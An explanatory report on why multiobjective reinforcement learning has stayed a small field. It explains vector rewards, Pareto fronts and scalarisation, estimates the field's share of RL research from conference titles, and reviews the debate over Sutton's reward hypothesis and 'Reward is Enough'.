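# Why multiobjective reinforcement learning has received far less attention than single-reward methods

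## Learning from one reward and from several: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to make a sequence of decisions. Researchers have applied it to problems such as controlling robots, playing games, and running elevators and power systems. As the program acts, it receives a numerical score, called the reward, and it learns to maximize its total reward. In nearly all of this work, the reward is a single number. Multiobjective reinforcement learning instead gives the program a separate number for each thing its designers care about, such as travel time and fuel use.

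Most practical decisions involve several objectives. For example, the operator of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant wants to generate electricity, supply water for irrigation and avoid floods. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) open *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* with this example, and observe that most research nonetheless assumes either a single objective or a simple linear combination of several. The possible reasons range from a philosophical claim about goals to the cost of computing time, and they all depend on a few definitions.

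### One reward

The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, which for a delivery robot might be its position in the building and the charge left in its battery. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. It may specify one action (a deterministic policy) or give probabilities for several (a stochastic one).

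A scalar reward is a single number that the agent receives at each time step. Textbooks build it into their first definitions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still does, defining the reward at each step as one real number that indicates how well the agent is doing.

What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards it collects over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return from time $t$ onwards is

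$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 1, 0 and 5 on three successive steps make a return of $1 + 0 + 0.81 \times 5 = 5.05$. In tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, researchers often leave the discounting out.

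The environment is usually partly random, and sometimes the policy is too, so the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. The value of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the ways a run might go. Value therefore includes the rewards the agent can expect later, while reward measures only the immediate result. A robot that turns back to its charger earns nothing on the way, but it may collect much more reward in the long run than one that carries on with a dying battery. The agent's goal is to choose the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

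The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and the discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

Two facts about the model explain a good deal of its appeal. Because the return is a sum, the value of a state breaks into two pieces, the next reward and the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

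$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V^\pi(s') \,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ the present state, $s'$ the next one, and $\mathbb{E}$ means "the average of". This is the Bellman equation, and most standard algorithms are ways of solving it. An algorithm can use it to improve its estimates one step at a time, without storing how the agent reached its current state. The other fact is a classical theorem. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) restates it: when the reward is a scalar and the return is a discounted sum of rewards, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The search can therefore ignore every policy that randomises or uses memory. Both facts can fail when there are several objectives.

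### Several rewards

A multiobjective Markov decision process, or MOMDP, differs from a single-objective one only in its reward function, which returns a vector, a list with one number for each of $d \geq 2$ objectives. In a well-known test problem, a submarine searches the sea floor for treasure, and its designers want it to bring back a valuable treasure quickly. The reward vector for this task has one entry for treasure found and another for time spent.

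Everything else stays as it was. The formula for the return still holds, with the vectors added entry by entry, and the value of a policy is now a vector of expected returns:

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma \mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2 \mathbf{r}_3 + \dots \,\right]$$

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, call multiobjective reinforcement learning a generalisation of the ordinary kind, which is the case $d = 1$. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) defines the return as a random vector that varies from run to run, and the value as its average. The difference between return and value matters a lot for some preferences.

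The main difference between one reward and several is in how policies are compared. With one reward, each policy's value from a given starting state is a single number, so either one policy is better or the two are equal, though the answer may differ between starting states. With several rewards, each value is a vector, and two vectors often have no order. If one policy does better on treasure but worse on time, the mathematics alone doesn't determine which is better, so "find the best policy" is not yet a well-defined instruction.

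A small example makes this concrete. Suppose that only four policies are available, and that each delivers fixed amounts of two goods, the same on every run:

| Policy | First good | Second good |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

C delivers more of both goods than D, so nobody who wants the goods has a reason to choose D. This is an example of Pareto dominance, where one policy is at least as good as another on every objective and better on at least one. In symbols, $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$ when $V_i^\pi \geq V_i^{\pi'}$ for every objective $i$ and $V_j^\pi > V_j^{\pi'}$ for some objective $j$.

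This is the only case of dominance in the table. A delivers more of the first good than C (10 to 4) but less of the second (0 to 4). A does not even dominate D, since D delivers three units of the second good and A delivers none. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, and here it consists of A, B and C. The front depends on which policies are available. D would join it if C were removed, and C would drop out if a policy that delivers (5, 5) were added.

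*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) and *MO-Playground* (2026) call the undominated policies the Pareto set and their value vectors the Pareto front. The surveys by Roijers and by Hayes use "front" for the policies themselves, as this report does. The distinction between policies and vectors has some practical importance, because policies that behave quite differently can have nearly the same vector. Mone and colleagues built a version of the submarine task in which neighbouring policies on the front head for opposite sides of the map. If one side were another country's waters, an operator would want to know which policies went there, and the values for treasure and time would not show it.

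### Choosing among undominated policies

Dominance rules out D but does not rank A, B and C. To choose among them, someone has to supply a further rule, usually a utility function $u$, which turns a vector of results into one number expressing how good those results are for the user. Turning several objectives into one number, by any formula, is called scalarisation. Once $u$ is fixed, any two policies can be compared again.

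Different users will have different functions. A trader who sells both goods at the same price cares about the total, and gets 10 from A, 10 from B, 8 from C and 6 from D. If the goods are left shoes and right shoes, a shoe seller cares about the number of pairs, which is the smaller of the two amounts, so A and B are worth 0, C is worth 4 and D is worth 3. The trader would choose A or B, while the shoe seller would choose C. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who, like the shoe seller, prefers a site with a little of two minerals to richer sites with only one, because a mixed output partly satisfies clients who want different things.

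Neither user picks D. More generally, if $u$ never falls when a result improves, a dominated policy can never have higher utility than the policy that dominates it. This is a weak condition on preferences, and Roijers and colleagues find it hard to think of a utility function that violates a slightly stronger version of it without a very unnatural idea of what a reward is. The condition also justifies discarding dominated policies before anyone knows what the user wants.

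Multiobjective researchers accept scalarisation in some form, because one policy has to run and whoever selects it has weighed the objectives somehow. Roijers and colleagues start from this premise, and allow that the weighing may happen only in the user's head. The two approaches differ mostly in when the weighing happens and who does it. With a scalar reward, an engineer does it before training, by deciding how many points to deduct for a flood. Hayes and colleagues object that this engineer is guessing both what the real decision makers (a government, in the case of a reservoir) prefer and how the agent's behaviour will respond to the points.

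Single-policy methods learn one policy for a trade-off that the user has stated in advance. Many of them adapt Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state. The multiobjective version stores a vector in place of each estimate and applies the utility function when it picks an action. Multi-policy methods learn a set of policies for many possible trade-offs and leave the choice among them for later. Of the four policies above, a single-policy method given the shoe seller's trade-off should return C, and a multi-policy method with no information about the user should return A, B and C.

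### When conversion to one reward fails

One objection to multiobjective methods is that a user with a utility function could apply it at the start to produce a scalar reward, then use the ordinary algorithms. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that a scalar reward can express every goal, implies that this should always be possible.

Roijers and colleagues answer by splitting the conversion into two steps. The first is to specify the scalarisation function, including any weights. The second is to construct an ordinary Markov decision process, with additive returns, in which every policy's expected return equals its scalarised value. They describe three situations in which one of these steps is impossible, infeasible or undesirable, and illustrate two of them with a public transport system that should keep both journey times and pollution low.

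In the unknown weights situation, the formula for combining the objectives is clear before training, but the weights become known only later. Suppose economists can put a price on the working time that commuters lose, and the operator must buy credits to cover its pollution. Both objectives are then amounts of money. But the credits trade on an open market and their price changes constantly, so nobody can write down the right scalar reward before training. Replanning a complex network every day at the latest price may be too slow. The operator can instead compute in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for any price, then look up the right one each morning. This takes more computation than finding a single policy, but the operator does it only once. If the operator could retrain overnight for little money, an ordinary scalar method would be enough.

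In the decision support situation, nobody can state the weights at any point. The economists may be unable to price the lost time. A new train line may spoil a beautiful view, and the designer may not know how to put a number on that. Often the decision belongs to a committee whose members want different things. A multi-policy method produces the candidate policies, and people choose among them by whatever informal process they like.

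An economist might reply that the view does have a price, which is the fall in value of the houses that lost it. Roijers and colleagues concede that scalarisation may be possible in principle, but argue that setting weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which people find much harder than choosing from actual alternatives. They point to decision analysis, where the standard practice is to show people the alternatives before asking for their preferences.

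An engineering case gives this some support. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, which the controller should engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions and found better policies. This is only one application, but it suggests that designers using a scalar reward may stop once the behaviour is acceptable, without discovering that better policies exist.

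Hayes and colleagues add three closely related situations. The agent may learn the user's preferences by asking questions during training. The preferences may change over time, as when a new government inherits a military purchasing programme. Or the user may review a chosen policy before it runs and discover that an objective was missing. In their example, a traffic system keeps overall pollution low but leaves it high around a school, so the designers split the pollution objective in two.

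In the known weights situation, by contrast, the user can state the utility function exactly before training, and the difficulty is constructing the ordinary decision process. In the shoe seller example, suppose the agent earns (0, 3) on one step and (3, 0) on the next, without discounting. The total is (3, 3), which makes three pairs. But an agent that scores each step separately takes the smaller number each time, which is 0, so its total is 0. The scalarised rewards no longer add up to the scalarised return, and the Bellman equation requires them to.

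The transport example extends to this case, although Roijers and colleagues do not extend it. If the operator pays nothing for pollution up to a yearly allowance and a heavy fine beyond it, how much one more tonne matters in November depends on how much the buses have emitted since January. The buses' current positions do not show this. The best policy may therefore need to remember past emissions, and for some utility functions it may also need to randomise.

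Designers can make the scalarised rewards additive again by including the relevant history in the state, but Roijers and colleagues warn that this may add so many states that the problem remains intractable. So even when the weights are known, they argue, conversion is possible but may not be worthwhile. They acknowledge that the difficulty disappears when the known utility function is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. The scalarised rewards are then additive, and the ordinary algorithms apply unchanged.

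## How small the field is, and how it grew

Reservoirs, bus networks and clutches are ordinary engineering problems, so one might expect a good part of reinforcement learning research to deal with several objectives explicitly. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, put the share at less than 1%. All three are multiobjective researchers at Australian universities, and they gave the figure in a forum post from about the beginning of 2022. (The post replies to a 2021 paper, and its reading list includes a preprint that appeared at the turn of that year.)

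By their account, reinforcement learning research goes back at least 40 years and expanded especially fast in the five years or so before they wrote. Multiobjective work barely existed until about 2013. It has grown quickly since then, but the rest of reinforcement learning has too, and multiobjective work remains a tiny share of the field.

The post names no database, search terms or yearly totals for its figure of "less than 1%", so the figure is best taken as an informed opinion. Its authors know this literature well, having written a fair amount of it, but they also have a reason to stress how small it is, because they argue that multiobjective methods deserve more attention. The figure is also imprecise, since a field at 0.9% is nine times the size of one at 0.1%.

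The claim about growth matters more than the field's exact size. If multiobjective learning were small only because it started late, its share should have risen as it matured. If its share has hardly moved, either something is still holding the work back or nothing is drawing researchers to it faster than to other topics.

### A rough check

No published count for the years since 2022 seems to exist, but conference programmes allow a rough one. The *Reinforcement Learning Journal* publishes the papers of the Reinforcement Learning Conference, a yearly meeting devoted to the subject. RLJ (2025) lists 115 papers and RLJ (2026) lists 150. A search of the titles gives the following numbers, with spelling variants included:

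| Words in the title | 2025 (115 papers) | 2026 (150 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| "multi-objective" or "MORL" | 1 (0.9%) | 3 (2.0%) |
| "safe", "safety", "constrained" or "constraint" | 7 (6.1%) | 9 (6.0%) |
| "multi-agent" or "MARL" | 8 (7.0%) | 18 (12.0%) |

The usual abbreviations are MORL for multiobjective reinforcement learning and MARL for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in the same environment.

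The first row roughly agrees with the estimate. The two years differ by only two papers, which is too few to show that the field has doubled its share. If the two volumes were a random sample of reinforcement learning research, their 4 papers out of 265 (1.5%) would be consistent with a true share of about 0.4% to 4%. But they aren't a random sample, because a specialist conference attracts work on methods, while many applied papers go to engineering journals, where the proportion could be higher or lower.

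Learning with several agents (third row) also extends the standard Markov decision process and makes the problem harder, yet it accounts for 26 titles over the two years, compared with 4 for several objectives. Reinforcement learning researchers are evidently willing to leave the standard model for a harder one, so a general preference for simple models can't be the whole explanation.

### What a count of titles misses

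Any count of this kind can miss relevant work, as the second row suggests. A researcher who wants a robot to move fast without hitting anyone may call the problem "safe" or "constrained" reinforcement learning, which means maximising one objective while keeping another within a limit. Such a problem has at least two objectives, but a search for "multi-objective" will not find it. (At least one of the 16 titles in that row uses "constraints" in an unrelated sense.) Multiobjective researchers also treat constrained problems as separate. Roijers and colleagues left them out of their 2013 survey, arguing that a constraint takes absolute priority over the other objectives and is therefore a different kind of thing.

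Labels can change even within one research group. The conference's only 2025 paper with "multi-objective" in its title is on fair policies, by Umer Siddique, Peilang Li and Yongcan Cao. In 2026 the same three, with Conor Wallace, had another paper on fairness there, whose title uses only the term "fair reinforcement learning". The search misses that paper, as well as a 2025 paper on learning from people's preferences that has "Pareto optimal" in its title. Research on language models also has its own vocabulary, although some of it uses the field's name, as in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (2025).

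Other papers involve several objectives but don't say so, and nobody would list them under multiobjective research. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of gridworlds, simple test problems in which an agent crosses a board of squares. The designer typically deducts a point for every step, so that the agent hurries, and deducts more for bumping into walls or stepping in puddles. The designer has therefore already combined two objectives, speed and care, into a single reward.

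The 1% figure counts only researchers who use explicitly multiobjective methods. The number who face several objectives must be far larger. The neglect is still real, because a designer who adds up penalties gets none of the benefits of a reward vector. But part of what looks like indifference to trade-offs is a choice to handle them in some other way, and a good explanation has to account for that choice.

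### From vector-valued decision processes to a field

In the late 1970s and the 1980s, researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, were already analysing Markov decision processes with vector rewards. The standard reference is D. J. White's work of 1982. In their 2024 review, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon credit White with showing that, when policies must be deterministic and the utility function is not a weighted sum, a policy whose choices change over time can dominate policies that depend only on the current state. White's result was about planning, where the probabilities are known in advance. Learning methods came later, and Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári published one of the first in 1998, for problems in which a fixed rule ranks all the possible vectors.

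A continuous line of research took longer still. Felten (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, describes the field as less than 20 years old, which would put its start after 2004. Vamplew and colleagues see very little work before 2013. The 1998 paper predates both, but it was one of a few scattered papers, and the disagreement is mostly about how many papers count as a field. The early work does show that researchers already had the basic model. White was writing about vector rewards several years before the invention of Q-learning, the standard algorithm for scalar rewards.

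Two surveys came out in 2013, one by Roijers and colleagues and the other by Liu, Xu and Hu. Liu and colleagues took it as an axiom that the solution is the Pareto front, while Roijers and colleagues derived the solution from what is known about the user's utility function. The literature Roijers and colleagues surveyed was "growing, albeit fragmented". Papers tackled different problems without stating their assumptions, and few explained why the problem needed a special method. The lack of explanation may partly account for the slow start, since an outside researcher reading one of these papers would often have found no reason to give up the ordinary algorithms.

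Hayes and colleagues set out to supply the reasons in their practical guide, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. Its paragraph on further applications also gives some idea of the field's growth. It cites 25 papers in 15 areas, including drug design, satellite communications, education and job scheduling, and all but one of the papers date from 2018 to 2020. A list of recent applications will favour recent papers, but this one suggests that people outside the core of the field had begun to find uses for the methods.

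Since then, authors have described the field as booming and as neglected, sometimes on the same page. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) refers to a "recent surge of interest", and Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew call the field "increasingly prominent" in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Yet *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) calls it relatively underexplored, and Felten notes a decade of growing attention but finds that it "still lags far behind RL". Both descriptions can be true. If a field holds a steady 1% of a literature that grows tenfold, the field also grows tenfold. Its researchers will see far more papers than they used to, while someone looking at the whole of reinforcement learning will notice no change in its share.

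Hostile reviewers may have rejected some multiobjective papers, but others have appeared at the main machine learning conferences. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, cites two from the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations and one from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

Some recent papers address surprisingly basic questions. Teoh and colleagues studied whether agents can cope with environments that differ from the ones they trained in. This is a large topic in ordinary reinforcement learning, but they found that earlier research on it had always assumed scalar rewards. To study it with vector rewards, they first had to build a set of test environments. The leading multiobjective algorithms generalised poorly when tested on them.

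*Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons* (d'Almeida and Mosse, 2026), one of the three papers from the 2026 conference, addresses an even older gap. It concerns tabular methods, the simplest kind, which keep a separate entry for every state. According to d'Almeida and Mosse, the existing tabular methods for learning many policies handle only tasks that end. Q-learning has handled endless tasks with a scalar reward since around 1990. One would expect such gaps in a field with few people, and they give newcomers a reason to stay with scalar methods, for which someone has usually done the groundwork.

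Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that multiobjective algorithms are less thoroughly optimised than scalar ones because fewer people have worked on them, particularly where the agent uses a neural network to handle a very large number of states. If weaker algorithms then discourage researchers, the neglect partly sustains itself, and a small initial disadvantage could have grown into a large one. That would fit the history, though nobody has measured the effect.

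### A small circle of authors

A few groups wrote much of the literature that defines the field. Four researchers at two universities, Amsterdam and Ballarat, wrote the 2013 survey. Three of them, Roijers, Vamplew and Dazeley, were also among the 18 who wrote the practical guide. Half of those 18 listed an address at either the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (six) or the National University of Ireland Galway (three). The Brussels university also hosts the website for the 2024 edition of MODeM, a workshop on multiobjective decision making that has run since at least 2021. The review by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, who work in Lyon, was one of the workshop's papers.

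Vamplew is a co-author of the 2013 survey, the practical guide, the estimate of 1% and the 2025 paper by Teoh and colleagues, and he sat on the jury for Felten's thesis. When several of these sources agree that the field is small, their agreement is therefore not independent evidence. Researchers further from this circle say much the same. Deschamps and colleagues find the field still sparse despite its growing popularity, and Borrel Miller and Hernández Castellanos (2025), in *A R2 Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write that it received little attention from reinforcement learning researchers until recent years. But authors have a reason to present their own topic as neglected, and neither remark is supported by a count.

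The group of researchers in the field seems to be growing. Of the four papers in the first row of the table, only one shares an author with the survey or the guide, Roxana Rădulescu, who is one of the guide's two lead authors. A small community can slow a field down, since it trains few students and reviews few papers, but it is hard to call the community's size a cause of the neglect because having few researchers is nearly the same thing as being neglected.

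### Several objectives outside reinforcement learning

Outside reinforcement learning, research on multiple objectives is a large field. Multiobjective optimisation is the search for good trade-offs in any kind of problem, such as designing a wing to be both light and strong. Most of these problems involve no sequence of decisions and no learning agent. Al-Jamimi and Binmakhashen (2022), in *A Scientometric Analysis of Multiobjective Optimization Research*, counted 29,032 journal articles and reviews on multiobjective optimisation from 1990 to 2019.

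Unlike the estimate of 1%, this number comes with a method. They searched the Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for twelve phrases, including "multiobjective optimization", "multi-objective evolutionary", "multi-objective programming" and "Pareto optimization", most of them in more than one spelling. Before they removed conference papers and various minor formats, the search had returned 44,358 items up to the end of 2019. The yearly numbers rose as follows:

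| Year | Articles and reviews |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 24 |
| 2000 | 226 |
| 2010 | 1,035 |
| 2013 | 1,574 |
| 2019 | 4,668 |

The authors of these papers came from about 127 countries, and a quarter of the papers had an author in China.

The 29,032 figure can't be compared directly with the 1%. Al-Jamimi and Binmakhashen counted papers but did not work out their share of all optimisation research, an enormous subject in which most work may also have a single objective. They also left out conference papers, which would be a bad rule for reinforcement learning, where conferences matter as much as journals.

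Still, 4,668 articles in one year show that engineers and scientists in general recognize that problems have several objectives, don't find Pareto fronts too abstract to use, and can publish the results. The reason multiobjective reinforcement learning has stayed small must therefore be specific to reinforcement learning: how its researchers think about goals, how its algorithms work, or what training an agent requires.

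Multiobjective reinforcement learning has always had a large stock of methods to draw on from multiobjective optimisation. Borrel Miller and Hernández Castellanos, for example, built a learning algorithm that uses the R2 indicator, a quality measure from that field. Felten finds that many recent multiobjective learning papers borrow in this way, although it is often unclear how the ideas of the two fields correspond.

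Multiobjective optimisation also started slowly. The first paper in the database dates from 1960, and only about 200 followed in the next 30 years. Publications rose steeply after 2000. In 2002 Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published NSGA-II, an algorithm that researchers in many fields went on to use, and by late 2020 the paper had 18,748 citations. Al-Jamimi and Binmakhashen regard it as the basis for later studies. Publications were already increasing before it appeared, so it can't have caused the whole rise. The example shows that a field can stay marginal for decades and then grow very fast, but it's unclear whether an equally convenient algorithm would have done as much for multiobjective reinforcement learning.

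### Explanations without tests

Felten says multiobjective reinforcement learning gets little attention because a large part of the reinforcement learning community doesn't know it exists. This is plausible, and someone who has tried to interest colleagues in the subject is in a position to notice it. But the thesis gives no data to support this explanation. The explanation is also incomplete, because it doesn't account for why awareness hasn't spread in the years since the surveys, and because some of the best-known people in reinforcement learning have heard of the idea and rejected it.

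No study appears to have tested the competing explanations. The most direct test would be to ask a few hundred reinforcement learning researchers whether their last problem had more than one objective, how they dealt with it, and whether they had considered a vector reward. Their answers would separate those who had never heard of the alternative from those who thought it unnecessary or had tried it and given up. Publication records could also help. If the cost of computing were the main obstacle, the share of multiobjective papers should rise as computing gets cheaper. If the main obstacle were a lack of shared software, the share should rise after good software appears. Checking either prediction would require a careful yearly count that includes work under other names, and nobody seems to have made one. Until the explanations are tested, researchers' reasons have to be inferred from what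 they write and from the difficulties they would face in using multiobjective methods.

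## The claim that one number can express every goal

The simplest reason to ignore vector rewards would be a belief that nobody needs them. Richard Sutton, who invented several of reinforcement learning's main algorithms, stated that belief in 2004. His reward hypothesis holds that any goal or purpose can sensibly be described as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) credits the idea to Sutton and also cites a 2017 statement of it by the reinforcement learning researcher Michael Littman.

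The reward hypothesis claims that a single number at each step is enough to express any goal, that these numbers should be added up over time, and that what matters is the average total over all the ways a run might go. Multiobjective researchers object mainly to the single number, though a risk-averse person may object to the averaging.

Sutton and Andrew Barto repeat the hypothesis in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018). The section that contains it, *Goals and Rewards*, also advises rewarding only the final goal. For example, a chess program should get 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It should get nothing for capturing pieces, because if it did, it might learn to capture pieces and still lose the game.

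On the single-reward view, many apparent objectives are means to a further one. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton explained how a chess program learns the value of a capture without any reward for it. The program continually predicts the final result. When it takes a piece, the prediction rises, and the rise reinforces the move. This is a good answer for chess, but it doesn't help the operator of a bus network who wants both short journeys and clean air, because neither is a means to the other.

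No survey seems to show how many researchers accept the hypothesis, but there are signs that it is a standard idea in the field. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of three dogmas that have shaped modern research. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) write in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that people often assume reward is general enough to express what they want. Abel and Herrmann (2025) presented the hypothesis to students at Edinburgh in a lecture. However, David Abel contributed to all three sources, and someone who has made a hypothesis a research topic is likely to think it matters.

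### "Reward is Enough"

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, all then associated with DeepMind, published "Reward is Enough". Its central claim is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". This is a claim about where abilities come from, whereas the 2004 hypothesis was about what a goal is. A squirrel that maximises some simple reward in a complicated forest has to learn to see, to remember where it hid its nuts and to deal with other squirrels. On this view, we don't need a separate theory of perception or memory to explain why the squirrel has those abilities.

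Sutton said in an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, published as AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it. An agent will still need a model of the world and good algorithms. He also granted that the idea is reductionist, but he didn't mind that, and suggested that people may just be very complicated reward maximisers.

The paper soon gained some standing, and Poole and Mackworth's general textbook on artificial intelligence opens its chapter on reinforcement learning with a quotation from it. It also drew critics, some of whom were not concerned with vector rewards. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces its outlook to behaviourism and to the economist's view of people as calculating maximisers of gain, an objection that would presumably also apply to methods with several rewards.

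The hypothesis as worded doesn't specify a scalar reward. But *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) notes that *Reward is enough* defines reward as a scalar and discusses multiple objectives in two places.

Silver and colleagues point out that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. A designer who has decided how much pollution is as bad as a late bus can write that decision into the reward, and the agent doesn't need to represent the two objectives separately. They also describe multiobjective learning as one of several formulations for particular cases. They argue that such a formulation may suit its application, but that a solution to a specialised problem usually doesn't generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases.

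This position is reasonable, since multiobjective researchers themselves accept that someone has to weigh the objectives before a policy can run. The weighing may as well happen at the start, so that researchers can concentrate on one kind of algorithm. Improving Q-learning helps every application that uses it, many more than would benefit from a better method for bus networks with a pollution allowance. Silver and Sutton had also seen the strategy work in AlphaZero, a program Silver helped to create, which learned chess and Go with the same general method. But a board game has an unusually clear single objective, so success there is weak evidence that weighing the objectives in advance is a good idea elsewhere. And if "weighted combinations" means weighted sums, there are trade-offs that no choice of weights will produce.

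Vamplew and colleagues write in their forum post that Sutton put the argument more bluntly after they gave a talk on multiobjective reinforcement learning in 2015, saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". The only source for the remark is this recollection, written down more than six years later by people who disagree with him. The remark could also be read mildly, as saying that a problem with several objectives is incomplete until someone decides how to compare the results, and that it then has one objective. Multiobjective researchers would accept the first of these two claims.

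### Many signals and still one reward

Four years later, Silver and Sutton (2025) returned to the subject of rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI systems should learn less from human writing and judgement, and more from the consequences of their own actions. They say the rewards could come from the many quantities an agent could measure in the world, such as costs, exam results, crop yields and carbon dioxide levels. They also concede, as a multiobjective researcher might, that earlier agents never got from "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards" to open-ended problems with "a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards".

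They sketch one possible design for such problems, using the example of a person who wants to get fitter. An assistant measures the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. A neural network takes in these measurements and the person's requests, and outputs a scalar reward for the agent to maximise. If the person is unhappy with the results, their feedback adjusts the network.

This design has most of the parts of a multiobjective method: several measurements, a user with preferences, and a formula that combines the measurements according to those preferences. But it combines them before the agent receives its reward, so the agent learns only how good its actions were under the current formula. If the user hurts a knee and starts to care far more about sleep than steps, the formula changes and the agent has to revise the estimates it built under the old one. An agent that had kept separate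 estimates for sleep and steps could recombine them the same day.

Sutton's interviews show the same pattern. He evidently doesn't deny that people and animals want many things, but he treats those things as terms in one total. He told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary". For a chess player it is winning, and for an animal it is roughly gaining pleasure and avoiding pain. He would add a component to the animal's reward for understanding its environment better. At a 2023 conference, he and the philosopher Julia Haas of DeepMind extended the reward hypothesis to morality. Taha reports from the session, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, that a person may pick up litter partly because other people's approval is rewarding.

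### Which problem is more general?

The reply to "Reward is Enough" has twelve authors, including several who wrote the field's main survey or its practical guide. They agree that maximising a scalar reward can produce learning, imitation and even a simple language, but doubt that it accounts for abilities that involve conflicting goals, such as persuading someone without losing their trust, or deciding how much effort to put into looking before acting.

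Vamplew and colleagues argue that the scalar problem is a special case of the multiobjective problem, the reverse of what Silver and colleagues claim. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one, while a method for one reward doesn't handle several.

A scalar reward is a vector reward with only one entry, so the vector problem is mathematically more general, but Silver and colleagues use "general" in a different sense. They claim that any goal, including one with several parts, can be turned into a problem with a scalar reward. Vector rewards widen the range of goals an agent can pursue only if this conversion sometimes fails, and whether it does is a question for mathematical proof.

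Even if one problem is clearly more general than another, that doesn't show which should be studied first. Newton was right to solve the motion of two bodies under gravity without waiting for a solution for three. In reinforcement learning, problems where the agent sees only part of the environment's state include the ordinary Markov decision process as a special case, yet courses still begin with the ordinary one. More general problems tend to be harder, and a method that covers them may do worse on the narrow case than a method built for it. This weakens the reply and "Reward is Enough" equally, since Silver and colleagues also use generality as a reason for preferring their own problem.

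The reply is stronger on changing goals. An agent that sees only a total reward can't learn about goals it isn't currently pursuing. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that sees each reward separately could adapt almost at once when its goals change.

Sutton has a partial answer. "We don't just learn from the reward," he told Patel. An agent also uses everything it observes to build a model of how the world responds to its actions, and that model is still good when the reward changes. In their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues concede this, but add that the agent would need many observations of the new reward before it could adapt. That is true if the agent has to discover the new reward by trial and error. But an agent with a good model could work out a new policy by planning if the user could give it the new reward formula.

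In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton said, with some hesitation, that the field has no examples of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. Javed, his co-founder at a new company, narrowed this to models whose abstractions the agent discovers for itself. Until agents can do this well, separate rewards have a practical advantage in learning speed wherever priorities change often. This does not contradict the reward hypothesis, which is only about what a reward can express.

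### Several drives in one animal

Vamplew and colleagues argue that if vector rewards are the better model of intelligence, evolved minds should show signs of them, and they find many. Mammals seek food, water, sex and company, and these drives have their own biological machinery. Even salt produces several signals, including those from taste receptors, swallowing, and detectors that track the concentration of the blood. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours or days. They conclude that no single reward signal could combine objectives with such different time scales.

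An agent can put one need ahead of another without a separate reward for each. A designer could deduct 10 points from a single reward for every second of pain, and a small, slowly growing amount for every hour without food. The agent would then attend to the pain first and eat later.

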